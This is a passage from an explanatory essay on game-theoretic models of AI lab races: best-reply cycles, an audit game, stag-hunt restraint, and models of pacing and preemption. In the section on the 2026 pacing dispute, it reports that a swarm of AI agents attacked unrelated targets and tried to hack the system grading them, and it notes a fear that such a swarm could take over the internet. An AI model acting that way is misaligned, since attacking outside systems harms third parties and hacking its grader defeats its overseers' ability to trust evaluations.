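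If the two sequences meet, there is only one equilibrium, and the actors reach it from any starting point. Milgrom and Roberts showed that this holds for a wide range of learning rules as well as for best replies. If the sequences don't meet, the actors end up somewhere between the highest and lowest equilibria, but they may never settle. For example, two labs that each match the other's last pace will swap paces forever if one starts slow, the other starts fast, and they always switch on the same day.

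Whether actions count as complements can depend on how one measures them. When Milgrom and Roberts extended their arms race model to many years, the theory applied if they described a country's strategy by the stock of weapons it held each year, but not if they described it by yearly purchases. The theory also applies to two Cournot firms if less output counts as the "higher" action for one of them. Reversing the order this way fails for three firms that are all substitutes for one another, because each firm's order would have to be the opposite of both of the others', which is impossible.

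### Finding the sign without measuring anything

For complements, the direction of some changes can be predicted without estimating the slopes. Milgrom and Roberts proved that if a change gives every actor a stronger reason to do more, neither the highest nor the lowest equilibrium can fall. In the arms race, if both countries come to value a lead more and the best response becomes 3 + y/3, the equilibrium rises from 3 to 4.5. A different upward-sloping response would change the size of the rise but not its direction. After the change, each country wants at least as many arms as before, and then wants more because its rival has more.

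Unlike loop analysis, this result also covers large changes and curved responses. If every lab copied at least part of its rivals' changes in pace, a rule that made speed less attractive to all of them could not raise the highest or lowest equilibrium pace.

Fixed points in between can behave differently. Suppose two labs have the same best response, made up of straight lines between these points:

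| Rival's pace | 0 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |

The labs choose the same pace at three fixed points: 2, 5 and 8. Suppose news makes each lab want to go half a unit faster, whatever its rival's pace. The lowest fixed point rises from 2 to 3 and the highest from 8 to 9, but the middle one falls from 5 to 4.5.

Labs that had been at 5 would speed up to 5.5, then 6.5, then 7.75, and on towards 9, rather than slow down to the middle point of 4.5. The slope around that point is 2, so each lab responds to a small deviation with one twice as large, and the labs move further away.

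If both labs' best responses have slope m and shift up by t, the fixed point moves by t/(1 − m). When m is between 0 and 1, the labs return to the fixed point after a small disturbance, and the fixed point moves in the direction of the shift; when m is above 1, the labs move away from the fixed point, and it moves in the opposite direction. In the 1940s, the economist Paul Samuelson called this kind of link between stability and the direction of movement the correspondence principle. An analyst who knows that an equilibrium is stable can use it to rule out movement opposite to the shift.

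The principle also explains why the formula gave a meaningless four-point fall in risk for the seven-flip example when the product of the slopes was 1.05. A fixed point with risk four points lower does exist, but the labs' responses move them away from it.

Echenique (1999) extended the idea to games of complements in general in *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, published in *Econometrica* in 2002. In these games, a change that encourages higher actions starts a learning process that leads upwards. If a method of picking equilibria gives a lower action after such a change, it must be picking unstable ones. The direction of change calculated at an unstable equilibrium like 5 therefore can't be used to predict what the labs will do.

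Even between stable equilibria, the change can go against the predicted direction if something else makes the actors jump from one equilibrium to another. Labs that moved from the old high point of 8 to the new low point of 3 would have slowed down despite the news. Echenique and Sabarwal, in *Strong Comparative Statics of Equilibria*, rule this out by giving a condition under which every new equilibrium is higher than every old one. In the two-lab example, this requires an upward shift of more than 1, which eliminates the low and middle points and leaves only the maximum pace of 10.

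Stability is less informative when actions are not complements. Quirk, Maybee and Bassett (1968) found in *Qualitative Economics and the Scope of the Correspondence Principle* that assuming stability helps more in the Morishima case, the two-camp pattern of links that Giordano and Altafini studied, than with other patterns of signs. So for three labs that all fill one another's gaps, knowing that they will settle may not be enough to tell which way each will move.

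Experiments support the view that unstable equilibria rarely matter in practice. *The Index +1 Principle* (McLennan, 2016) describes a study by Cox and Walker in which pairs of people played competing Cournot firms and were randomly re-paired in each of 30 periods. One version of the game had two stable equilibria, each with a single firm serving the whole market, and an unstable one in which both firms produced. Play generally converged to an equilibrium, but never to the unstable one. The paper also reviews an experiment in which a laboratory market had an unstable equilibrium that treated both sides equally. Prices moved away from it towards very unequal outcomes, which surprised some of the experimenters.

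## When repeated responses cycle

Some games have no fixed point in which each side keeps to a single action. If one side wants to match the other's action and the other wants to avoid a match, one of them always has a reason to switch. Their best replies then form a loop, which game theorists call a best-reply cycle. Inspections are a standard example.

### An audit game

Suppose a regulator decides each month whether to audit an AI lab, and the lab decides whether to violate a safety rule. The lab gains 2 from a violation the regulator misses and loses 8 from one the regulator catches. The regulator loses 1 whenever it audits and gains 4 if it catches a violation, so a successful audit leaves it 3 better off. Each cell gives the lab's payoff, then the regulator's.

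| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab violates** | −8, 3 | 2, 0 |
| **Lab complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Start with a lab that complies and a regulator that doesn't audit:

1. The lab starts violating, because 2 beats 0.
2. The regulator starts auditing, because 3 beats 0.
3. The lab goes back to complying, because 0 beats −8.
4. The regulator stops auditing, because 0 beats −1.

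Both sides are now back where they started. The loop passes through all four cells, so none of them is a Nash equilibrium and no starting point avoids the loop. Someone who asks whether the lab will violate gets "yes" after one or two steps of reasoning and "no" after three or four, and then the same four answers repeat.

The game does have a fixed point if both sides can randomise. If the regulator audits with probability q, a violation earns the lab 2(1 − q) − 8q on average, while complying earns 0. The two are equal when q = 0.2. The lab would always violate if the regulator audited less often than that, and never violate if the regulator audited more often.

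Now suppose the lab violates with probability v. An audit earns the regulator 4v − 1 on average, and doing nothing earns it 0, so the two are equal when v = 0.25. If the regulator audits 20% of the time and the lab violates 25% of the time, neither can gain by changing its behaviour. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium. Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs, because it has to make the other side indifferent between its two options.

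The average frequencies of violations and audits over the cycle differ from those in the mixed equilibrium. In the cycle, the lab violates in two of the four steps and the regulator audits in two, so violations are twice as common as in equilibrium and audits are two and a half times as common.

The lab spends half its time violating, however fast either side reacts. If the regulator takes a months to react and the lab takes b months, each cycle contains a + b months of violations and a + b months of compliance. Reaction speed affects only how long violations go unaudited. The lab violates without being audited an eighth of the time if the regulator reacts in one month and the lab in three, and three eighths of the time if those delays are swapped.

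The cycle is also bad for the lab. Its payoffs over the four steps are 2, −8, 0 and 0, an average of −1.5, whereas it could get 0 by always complying. A lab that noticed the pattern would have a reason to stop following it, so a cycle this simple might not last long between careful opponents.

### Higher penalties and fewer audits

Suppose a new law raises the lab's loss from 8 to 18. The lab is now indifferent when 2(1 − q) = 18q, which gives q = 0.1, half the previous audit rate. The regulator's own payoffs haven't changed, so the lab still violates 25% of the time. Violations that escape an audit therefore rise from 20% of months to 22.5%.

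Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, made this argument about crime in general. He showed that, in equilibrium, the size of the penalty affects how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it. He called the opposite view the Robinson Crusoe fallacy because it treats a rational opponent as part of nature, like the weather. He found examples in writing on regulation and international economic sanctions.

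By the same algebra, a government that wants fewer violations should change the regulator's payoffs. If an audit cost 0.5 instead of 1, the equilibrium rate of violations would fall to 12.5%.

Tsebelis's result compares equilibria and doesn't describe the transition between them. Just after the penalty rises, the regulator is still auditing 20% of the time, so the lab's average payoff from a violation is 2 × 0.8 − 18 × 0.2 = −2, and it stops violating. The lab has a reason to start again only after the regulator notices that its audits find nothing and cuts them back. Someone who studied only the first few months would therefore conclude that the penalty worked.

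The result also assumes that catching a violation is worth the same to the regulator whatever the penalty. If the regulator kept the fine, or won more credit for catching a more serious offence, a higher penalty would make audits more attractive. If the value of a catch rose from 4 to 8, violations would fall to 12.5%. Tsebelis's result therefore doesn't hold in every inspection game. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging compliance*, studied a version in which standard theory predicts that fines deter violations, and in their experiment fines did.

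People may not reason in the way the equilibrium requires. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) had 196 people in Leipzig play a game in which pairs could steal from each other's accounts while an inspector watched each of them. Stealing gained a player 5 points. Each session had 15 rounds with a penalty of 6 points and 15 with a penalty of 25. In equilibrium, the higher penalty should have cut inspections from 83% to 20% and left theft at 50%. Inspections fell by less than predicted, and theft fell more strongly than inspections did. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment deters because people don't fully work out how their opponents will respond to it.

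Enforcers may even respond in the opposite direction. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 people into groups of three where one member could take money meant for a charity. Another member saw the sanction for taking and then paid for a chance of detection between 25% and 85%. Higher sanctions went with more monitoring when a participant had chosen the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. The potential takers expected about the same chance of detection at every sanction, but took less often when the sanction was higher.

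Each group played only once, and the monitor moved after seeing the sanction, so this was not a test of the repeated audit game. Still, the two experiments together give little support to the claim that a higher penalty leaves violations unchanged. Tsebelis's argument is more useful as a reminder that the regulator will respond too, and that the direction of its response has to be checked.

### Learning from the whole record

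An actor could choose its best response to how often its rival has taken each action so far, rather than responding only to the last one. Game theorists call this rule fictitious play. In the audit game, the long-run frequencies under this rule approach 20% for audits and 25% for violations.

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley showed that fictitious play can cycle too if each player has three actions. In one version of his game, two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. A player scores a point if their number is exactly one above the other's, and 1 counts as one above 3. This is rock-paper-scissors with the same payoff for losing as for tying. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

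Under fictitious play, each player chooses the number one above the rival's most common choice so far. Suppose that player A starts with 1 and player B with 2, and that a player whose rival's record shows a tie sticks with the current choice. They then play as follows:

| A's choice | B's choice | Rounds in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 |
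| 1 | 3 | 19 |
| 1 | 2 | 29 |
| 3 | 2 | 44 |
| 3 | 1 | 66 |

After six runs the players are back at 1 and 2, but they now stay there for 29 rounds instead of one. The runs keep getting longer because a rival's new choice has to overtake the old one in a record that keeps growing. The frequencies never settle. A chose 1 in 66% of the first 74 rounds, but in only 27% of the first 184.

Collecting more data doesn't help these players, since each is learning about a rival who is learning about them. When Pangallo and colleagues simulated fictitious play on games with random payoffs, the runs that failed to converge showed the same pattern as Shapley's example, with periods that grew exponentially.

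### How common cycles are

The potential games, dominance-solvable games and games of complements described earlier have no best-reply cycles. To find out how typical such games are, Pangallo and colleagues generated two-player games with random payoffs and counted the cycles and fixed points in each. They varied the number of actions and how much the players' interests conflicted.

The number of actions and the correlation between the two players' payoffs both affected the frequency of cycles a great deal. With 10 actions each and a correlation of −0.7, meaning that what is good for one player is usually bad for the other, 97.3% of games had at least one cycle. With 30 actions each and unrelated payoffs, 84% did, including 36% that had no fixed point and 48% that had both a cycle and a fixed point.

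They then tested whether these loops matter when players learn in more realistic ways, by simulating six learning rules on 1,000 random games with 20 actions each, from 100 starting points per game. The relative size of a game's loops and fixed points explained more than three quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. That was true even of a rule in which players predict their opponent's next move and respond to the prediction, although a particular game often converged under some rules and not others. But players who failed to converge seldom followed the best-reply loop. Their behaviour was typically chaotic, so a loop in the table is better evidence that play won't settle than of the pattern it will follow.

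Whether repeated responses cycle also depends on how the players' payoffs are related. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026) compares five kinds of random two-player games. If both players always receive the same payoff, there are no loops, and a game with 10 actions per player has about five fixed points on average. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, only about one in 9,000 games of that size has a fixed point.

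Karelas and colleagues also calculated the expected number of loops of each length. In large games of pure conflict or with unrelated payoffs, the average number of four-step loops, like the one in the audit game, is 1/2. The average is 1/3 for six-step loops, 1/4 for eight-step loops, and so on. Going from 100 actions to 10,000 adds only about 2.3 loops in total but makes the longest loop about ten times as long. If the two players are in mirror-image positions, as two similar labs might be, six-step loops are twice as common.

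With more than two players, the order of moves is decisive. Heinrich and colleagues studied random games in which players take turns making best responses. About 63% of large random games have a fixed point in which nobody randomises. Heinrich and colleagues proved that if the players move in a fixed order, their chance of reaching one falls towards zero as the game grows. If the next player is chosen at random, the players nearly always reach a fixed point when one exists. Earlier work had proved this for many players with two actions each, and simulations suggest it holds more widely. Random order lets the players escape from loops, as in the earlier three-player example, but they take longer to reach a fixed point than fixed-order players who reach one.

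With two players, the order of moves doesn't affect the chance of reaching a fixed point, because a player who gets two turns in a row repeats the same best response. That chance is roughly √(π/m) when each player has m actions, or about 32% for 30 actions and 18% for 100. With 100 actions each, the players have about a 99% chance of reaching a fixed point or entering a loop within 42 moves. A long chain of reasoning of the form "we do this, then they do that" is therefore likely to start repeating well before anyone has considered every option.

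These percentages describe random tables, but competition between AI labs is not random. If a lab responds to a slightly faster rival in nearly the same way as to the rival's old pace, neighbouring entries in the table will be similar, whereas in a random table they are unrelated. Pangallo and colleagues accept that real games may be unusual, but say that somebody should then explain why. By that standard, an analyst who assumes that responses will settle first needs to name the feature of the contest that rules out cycles, such as actions that are complements.

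### A cycle driven by reasoning ahead

In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) found that thinking ahead drove cycles in an experiment with a larger relative of Shapley's game. Earlier theory had suggested that anticipation would help prevent cycles. The economist Reinhard Selten proved in 1991 that, in a large class of games with mixed equilibria, adding anticipation to sufficiently slow learning makes the equilibria locally stable.

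In the Mod Game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 24, arranged in a circle on a screen. A player scores a point for every other player whose number is exactly one lower, and 1 counts as one above 24. The game uses this many numbers because, with only three, an observer couldn't tell someone who has reasoned three steps ahead from someone who hasn't reasoned at all. In the only equilibrium, everyone picks at random from all 24.

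The players were 123 psychology students at Indiana University, in 22 groups of 2 to 10. Each group played 200 rounds, with six seconds to choose in each, and saw everyone's choices and scores after every round. About half of the groups played with the rule reversed, so that players scored for being one below someone else. The students received 10 cents a point for 20 rounds picked at random, an average of $1.33.

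Group members bunched together on the circle rather than playing at random, and they moved round it in the direction that the scoring rule rewarded, usually landing 4 to 8 places beyond their own last choice. The average hop was 4.7 places and grew by about 1.7 places over the 200 rounds. Group size made no significant difference. A statistical test for regular rhythms confirmed that choices rose and fell periodically, especially in the second half of the session. Players also earned more than they would have in equilibrium, because bunching put more of them one place above somebody else.

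Frey and Goldstone interpreted the hops as reasoning about reasoning. A player who expects the others to stay put should move one place past them, and a player who expects them to reason the same way should move further still. They counted two places as one level of reasoning, which put the average hop at 2.35 levels and its growth over the session at nearly one more. Each additional level moved a player further round the circle but no closer to choosing at random, so in this game deeper reasoning sped up the cycle instead of damping it.

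The number of reasoning steps is less certain than the existence of the cycle. If each level is one best response to the level below, as in the usual level-k model, each level adds one place and the same hop corresponds to nearly five levels. Both conversions assume that someone who doesn't think ahead repeats their last choice, which Frey and Goldstone admit is hard to defend. They also inferred how much the students reasoned from the hops and from what the students said afterwards, instead of varying it experimentally. With six seconds a round, some students may have used only the circle on the screen to judge how far to jump.

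Not every group followed the pattern. Two were hard to tell apart from random play, one settled on hops of 12 places, and another kept accelerating until it was in effect going backwards. Frey and Goldstone left out every session in which someone repeated the same number for 25 rounds or more, but including them didn't change the main results.

### Hungry lions and a lamb

A chain of reasoning can also fail to settle when the players' moves don't cycle. In *King of the Hill*, Dufwenberg and Van Essen (2016) describe an old puzzle in which hungry lions stand in a line in front of a sleeping lamb. The first lion can eat the lamb, but it then turns into a sleeping lamb, which the next lion can eat. This continues until a lion declines to eat or no lions are left. Each lion prefers eating and surviving to going hungry, and going hungry to being eaten. The puzzle is whether the first lion will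 eat the lamb.

A single lion eats the lamb because no other lion is left to eat it afterwards. If there are two lions, the first leaves the lamb alone because the second would then eat it. If there are three, the first can eat safely because two lions remain, and the next one won't risk eating it. If there are four, the first declines because three lions would remain, and the next one could safely eat it. The first lion therefore eats the lamb if the number of lions is odd and leaves it alone if the number is even.

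The answer does not converge as the line grows. In the earlier example, each lab responded to the other's change with one half as large, so the twentieth response was small enough to ignore. Here the last lion matters as much as the second, so adding a hundredth lion to the back of the line changes what the first one does.

An analyst who knows only that there are about a hundred lions therefore can't predict much better than chance whether the first lion eats. If the number is equally likely to be any whole number from 90 to 110, the chance that the first lion eats is 10 in 21, or 48%.

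Small doubts about each link have the same effect. Suppose there are 20 lions, and each independently has a 90% chance of being hungry. The lions know which of them are hungry, but the analyst doesn't. The chance that an even number are hungry is (1 + 0.8²⁰)/2, or 50.6%. With only three lions, the analyst would give the lamb a 76% chance of being eaten. A short chain whose answer alternates can therefore be informative, but a long one is close to a coin toss even if every link is 90% certain.

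Dufwenberg and Van Essen suggest that the lamb could stand for a dictator and the lions for ministers who might overthrow him. They tested the puzzle on students in Alabama, replacing the lamb with a hill to capture. A player who held the hill at the end got $8, one who never tried for it got $4, and one who took it and then lost it got nothing. Players wrote down what they would do in each position before learning their place in line.

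With two players, 87% of participants wrote down the plan that the theory predicts, compared with 24% with three players and 19% with four. Practising first on the two-player game raised the three- and four-player figures to 59% and 43%. The most common alternative was to charge only from the last position, where nobody could take the hill away. If everyone follows that plan, the hill stays empty with either three or four players, and the odd-even pattern disappears. A forecast that flips with each extra player may therefore be wrong about real people even when the analyst has counted the players correctly.

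### What remains of the sign

If responses cycle, an analyst may still be able to tell whether a move helps, but only after choosing what to measure. One option is the average over the whole loop. The equilibrium is easier to calculate, but it doesn't always equal that average. The three Cournot firms in the earlier example alternated between outputs of 19 and 11, which average 15, the same as their equilibrium. The four firms ended up alternating between 0 and 30, which also average 15, but their equilibrium was 12.

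Suppose the government taxes the four firms, so that each firm's best response becomes half the difference between 50, instead of 60, and its rivals' output. Each firm now alternates between producing 0 and 25, instead of 0 and 30, so the tax has reduced its average output from 15 to 12.5. But someone who compared a period just before the tax, when output was 0, with a period just after it, when output was 25, would conclude that the tax had made the firms produce more.

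Which measure to use depends on the kind of harm. If the harm builds up gradually, the average is the natural choice. If a single bad period could do irreversible damage, the peak matters more, and a move that lowers the average but raises the peak could be a mistake.

In Shapley's game, the average to date never settles, because the runs lengthen in proportion to all the play before them. An analyst can give a range for the average, but not a single long-run figure.

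The sign of an effect can also hold at one phase of the loop and not at another. In the audit game, the lab would always violate the rule if there were no regulator. With a regulator, the two sides go round the loop and the lab violates only half the time, so the regulator helps on average. During the violating half, though, the lab behaves just as it would have without one. An analyst who knows that the lab is complying and the regulator has just stopped its audits can predict that a violation comes next, while one who knows only that the two are somewhere in the loop has an even chance of being right about what the lab is doing.

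## Racing and restraint as two possible resting points

Even if responses die away, the argument stays open when they can settle at more than one pace. The two labs with the bent best response described earlier had stable fixed points at paces of 2 and 8 and an unstable one at 5. Suppose both labs are at 8 and lab A temporarily cuts its pace to 5.5, without any lasting change in what it wants. Lab B's best response to 5.5 is 6, A's best response to 6 is 7, and both labs climb back to 8. If A cuts to 4.5 instead, B responds with 4, A responds with 3, and both labs slide down to 2.

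A cut of 2.5 therefore has no lasting effect, while a cut of 3.5 lowers the labs' combined pace by 12 units. In both cases the labs follow the same rule and the chain converges, so to predict the outcome an analyst would also need to know whether the cut left A above or below 5.

The cut can't raise risk here, because the labs' paces are complements. But A may still regret it, since A loses business while it waits for B. Whether A sees restraint as worthwhile depends on what it expects B to do.

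### How much confidence restraint needs

Game theorists study this problem with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. In the version below, each cell gives lab A's payoff per month, then lab B's.

| | B slow | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A slow** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A fast** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

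Here each lab prefers to do the same as the other, unlike in the earlier slow-or-fast example, where B preferred to go fast whatever A did. Both going slow and both going fast are therefore Nash equilibria. Someone who starts from either one will stay there, however many times they add "but they would expect that."

Suppose A thinks B will go slow with probability p. Going slow earns A 10p on average, and going fast earns it 8p + 4(1 − p), so slow is better if p is above 2/3. More generally, if restraint gains a lab G when its rival is also restrained, and costs it L when its rival races, restraint pays when:

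p > L/(L + G)

Here G is 2 and L is 4. Both labs would be better off if both went slow, but a lab that thought its rival had a 60% chance of going slow would do better by going fast.

Shared danger lowers the confidence a lab needs to choose restraint. If racing by either lab creates a danger that lowers both labs' payoffs by 6, going fast against a slow rival is worth 2 instead of 8, so G rises to 8. L stays at 4, because A suffers the danger from B's racing whether or not A races too. Restraint is now the better choice if p is above 1/3. If the danger lowered payoffs by 36, a p of 10% would be enough. But the threshold never reaches zero, so both labs going fast remains an equilibrium however great the danger is.

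The result changes if A's restraint reduces the danger even while B races. Suppose two racing labs are twice as dangerous as one and lower each lab's payoff by 12. A then gets −8 from racing alongside B and −6 from staying slow, so staying slow is its best response to anything B does, and restraint is the only equilibrium left. Much of the disagreement between formal models of AI races comes from different assumptions about whether one lab's restraint reduces the danger while another races.

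The outcome also depends on who responds first. In the original table, if both labs are going fast and A slows down, B's best response is to slow down too, and A then has no reason to speed up. But if A gives up waiting and speeds up before B responds, both labs are going fast again. A loses 4 a month while it waits, then earns 6 a month more than it originally did once B slows down. If B takes three months to respond, A recovers its losses two months after B does so.

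### The 2026 dispute over pacing

Anthropic argued against pausing alone on the grounds that rivals would press ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same name, quotes the company's view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

The essay, published in September, therefore asked different things of one company and of all companies together. Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only the first of three steps, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would together limit the rate of progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. In July, the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter had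 likewise asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

The argument against assuming that a rival will press ahead is that the danger threatens the rival too. Amodei's main example was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, and he urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had been its own. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces the general point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that rivals can restrain each other when they share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome.

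The heads of rival labs OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, voiced support, as did Elon Musk. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators, in a reply that the blogger Manton Reece quoted in a post also called *Pacing the Frontier*. But a lab that planned to race could have done the same, because letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up speed, and endorsing a joint slowdown requires no sacrifice. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the agreement a rare moment but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

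Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry regulate itself, pointing out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower one. A slowdown that preserves the current order may be worth much more to the leader than to a lab that is behind. In the stag hunt table, if joint restraint were worth only 7 to lab B, B would go fast even if it trusted A to slow down.

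The United States and China face the same problem on a larger scale. In his November essay, Amodei wanted the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asked how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. If China expects joint restraint to leave it permanently behind, it may prefer to race even if it takes the danger seriously.

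The two sides also disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and that American companies therefore probably can't do it without an international agreement.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

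Formal work on AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, competition pushes developers to skimp on safety, and knowing more about a rival's progress can make this worse. Each developer chooses once, so nobody can slow down and see what the others do.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold.

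Until a disaster happens, firm 1's profit is exp(αA₁ − βA₂) and firm 2's is exp(αA₂ − βA₁), where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing profile, in which both firms always go at full speed, with a pacing profile. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race to some distance above the threshold and then pause until its rival or safety catches up. Firms that are level with each other and with the threshold move along it together at speed g.

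To find out which profile is an equilibrium, we can compare the risk with what a firm gives up by pacing. If both firms pace instead of racing, their profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm paces while its rival races, its profits grow more slowly by (1 − g)α, which is a bigger sacrifice because the rival's progress still hurts it. These two amounts are the boundaries between the three regions. (If the risk changes with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.) With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1:

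| Effective hazard | Equilibria | What happens if one firm slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | The rival races on and the slower firm loses ground |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | It depends on what the rival does when the firms are level |
| Above 1 | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing briefly, even if the rival always races |

Lasting restraint is impossible in the low-risk region because a firm can always guarantee itself the value of racing. If it goes at full speed from a tie, nobody can overtake it. So if racing together is worth more than pacing together, one of the firms will break away.

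Fudenberg and Koh show that in the high-risk region the two firms won't both race in every situation, but they don't show that the firms pace from every starting point.

In this model, only the more capable firm creates danger. If two firms are level and one slows down while the other keeps racing, the danger is the same as if both had raced, which is Anthropic's point about the front-runner. A slowdown by the leader reduces the danger, but only until the follower catches up.

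### The price of trying

An example from Fudenberg and Koh shows how much a leader risks in the middle region. The leader is level with the safety threshold and the follower is 0.1 behind, with an effective hazard of 0.9. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader, measured against its initial profits. Moving along the threshold until the follower catches up is worth 0.340 if the follower then races on and the leader joins in. The same formulas give 0.370 if both firms then pace instead.

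The leader thus could gain 0.025 or lose only 0.005. By the stag hunt formula, it should slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17% likely to pace. Irving's proposal for a lab to pause alone and resume if nobody follows has the same structure.

The low confidence threshold depends on the leader being able to speed up again. Suppose the risk above the threshold is always 0.9 and a leader that slows down can never go faster than g again. If the follower races on, the leader's attempt is worth 0.291, so the leader loses 0.054 instead of 0.005. The confidence it needs rises from 17% to 68%. *Racing to Ruin*, a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh, studies a race in which stopping is irreversible.

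The starting point matters even if both firms follow the pacing profile. With the same constant risk and the example's discount rate of 3, level firms that start 0.05 above the threshold pause to let safety catch up, while those that start 0.1 above it race forever because they would lose too much by waiting. Profit-seeking firms are less likely to accept a slowdown on their own if Lifland is right that the world needs many years of it than if Amodei's year or two is enough.

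### Faster safety and safer racing

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less speed. In the example, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so firms that face a constant risk of 0.3 can now sustain pacing when they could not before. If the risk grows with distance from the threshold, faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, which makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, this second effect never outweighs the first. But if the risk is proportional to distance and small enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

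Making racing safer without raising the threshold can increase the risk firms face. Suppose g is 0.5 and a new safeguard cuts the constant risk above the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4. Firms that were already racing are now safer, but firms that were pacing along the threshold previously faced no risk. Racing is now the only equilibrium, so they face a risk of 0.4.

The model assumes that the firms' choices don't affect the speed of safety progress. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the risks from the weak models of the time, whereas today's are a "gold mine of insight". If safety research needs capable models, slowing down too early would also slow safety progress. On the other hand, the model assumes that firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about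 harm to society. The model also assumes that firms can see each other's progress, and pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

### When ruin is the same for everyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual work that people can, and the first deployment ends the game. Let V be the value of the system, I the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and D what a catastrophe would cost each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

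Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

Both payoffs contain the same catastrophe term, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. Tan's "suicide region" is the set of cases in which players rush to deploy even though the leader expects to lose by deploying.

Suppose π = 0.8, V = 5, I = 1 and D = 20. The leader gets −1 and the follower gets −4, so each player would rather go first. If D rises to 100, the payoffs fall to −17 and −20, but the leader's advantage is still 3.

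This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose two players each get 0 if both wait, and if both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first, so they average −2.5 when D is 20. Waiting gains a player 1 if the rival also waits and loses it 1.5 if the rival doesn't, so waiting is better if the player is more than 60% confident that the rival will wait. When D is 100, waiting gains 17 and still loses only 1.5, so 9% confidence is enough. The size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only to a player who is sure that the rival is about to deploy.

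Tan does assume something close to this, describing a race already under way in which the rival accelerates by default. But in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

Joint waiting may also unravel. With D at 20, deployment becomes profitable in itself once V reaches 6.25. If V is rising and A expects B to deploy at that point, A would rather deploy just before. B, expecting this, would rather deploy earlier still, and so on down to a V of 1.25, where leading is no better than following. Here each extra step of reasoning makes the outcome more dangerous. The players could avoid this if they expected the system to become safe before it became so valuable, or if they agreed to share the benefits. In Tan's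 model, splitting the prize equally removes the reason to go first.

Danger can even encourage racing if each player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × D, which is 2 when D is 20 and 10 when D is 100. Tan finds this reasoning in the justifications that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given for taking part in the race. Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, though he says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

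### A single choice between racing and pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A state that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win. The key quantity is C, the harm from losing control as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

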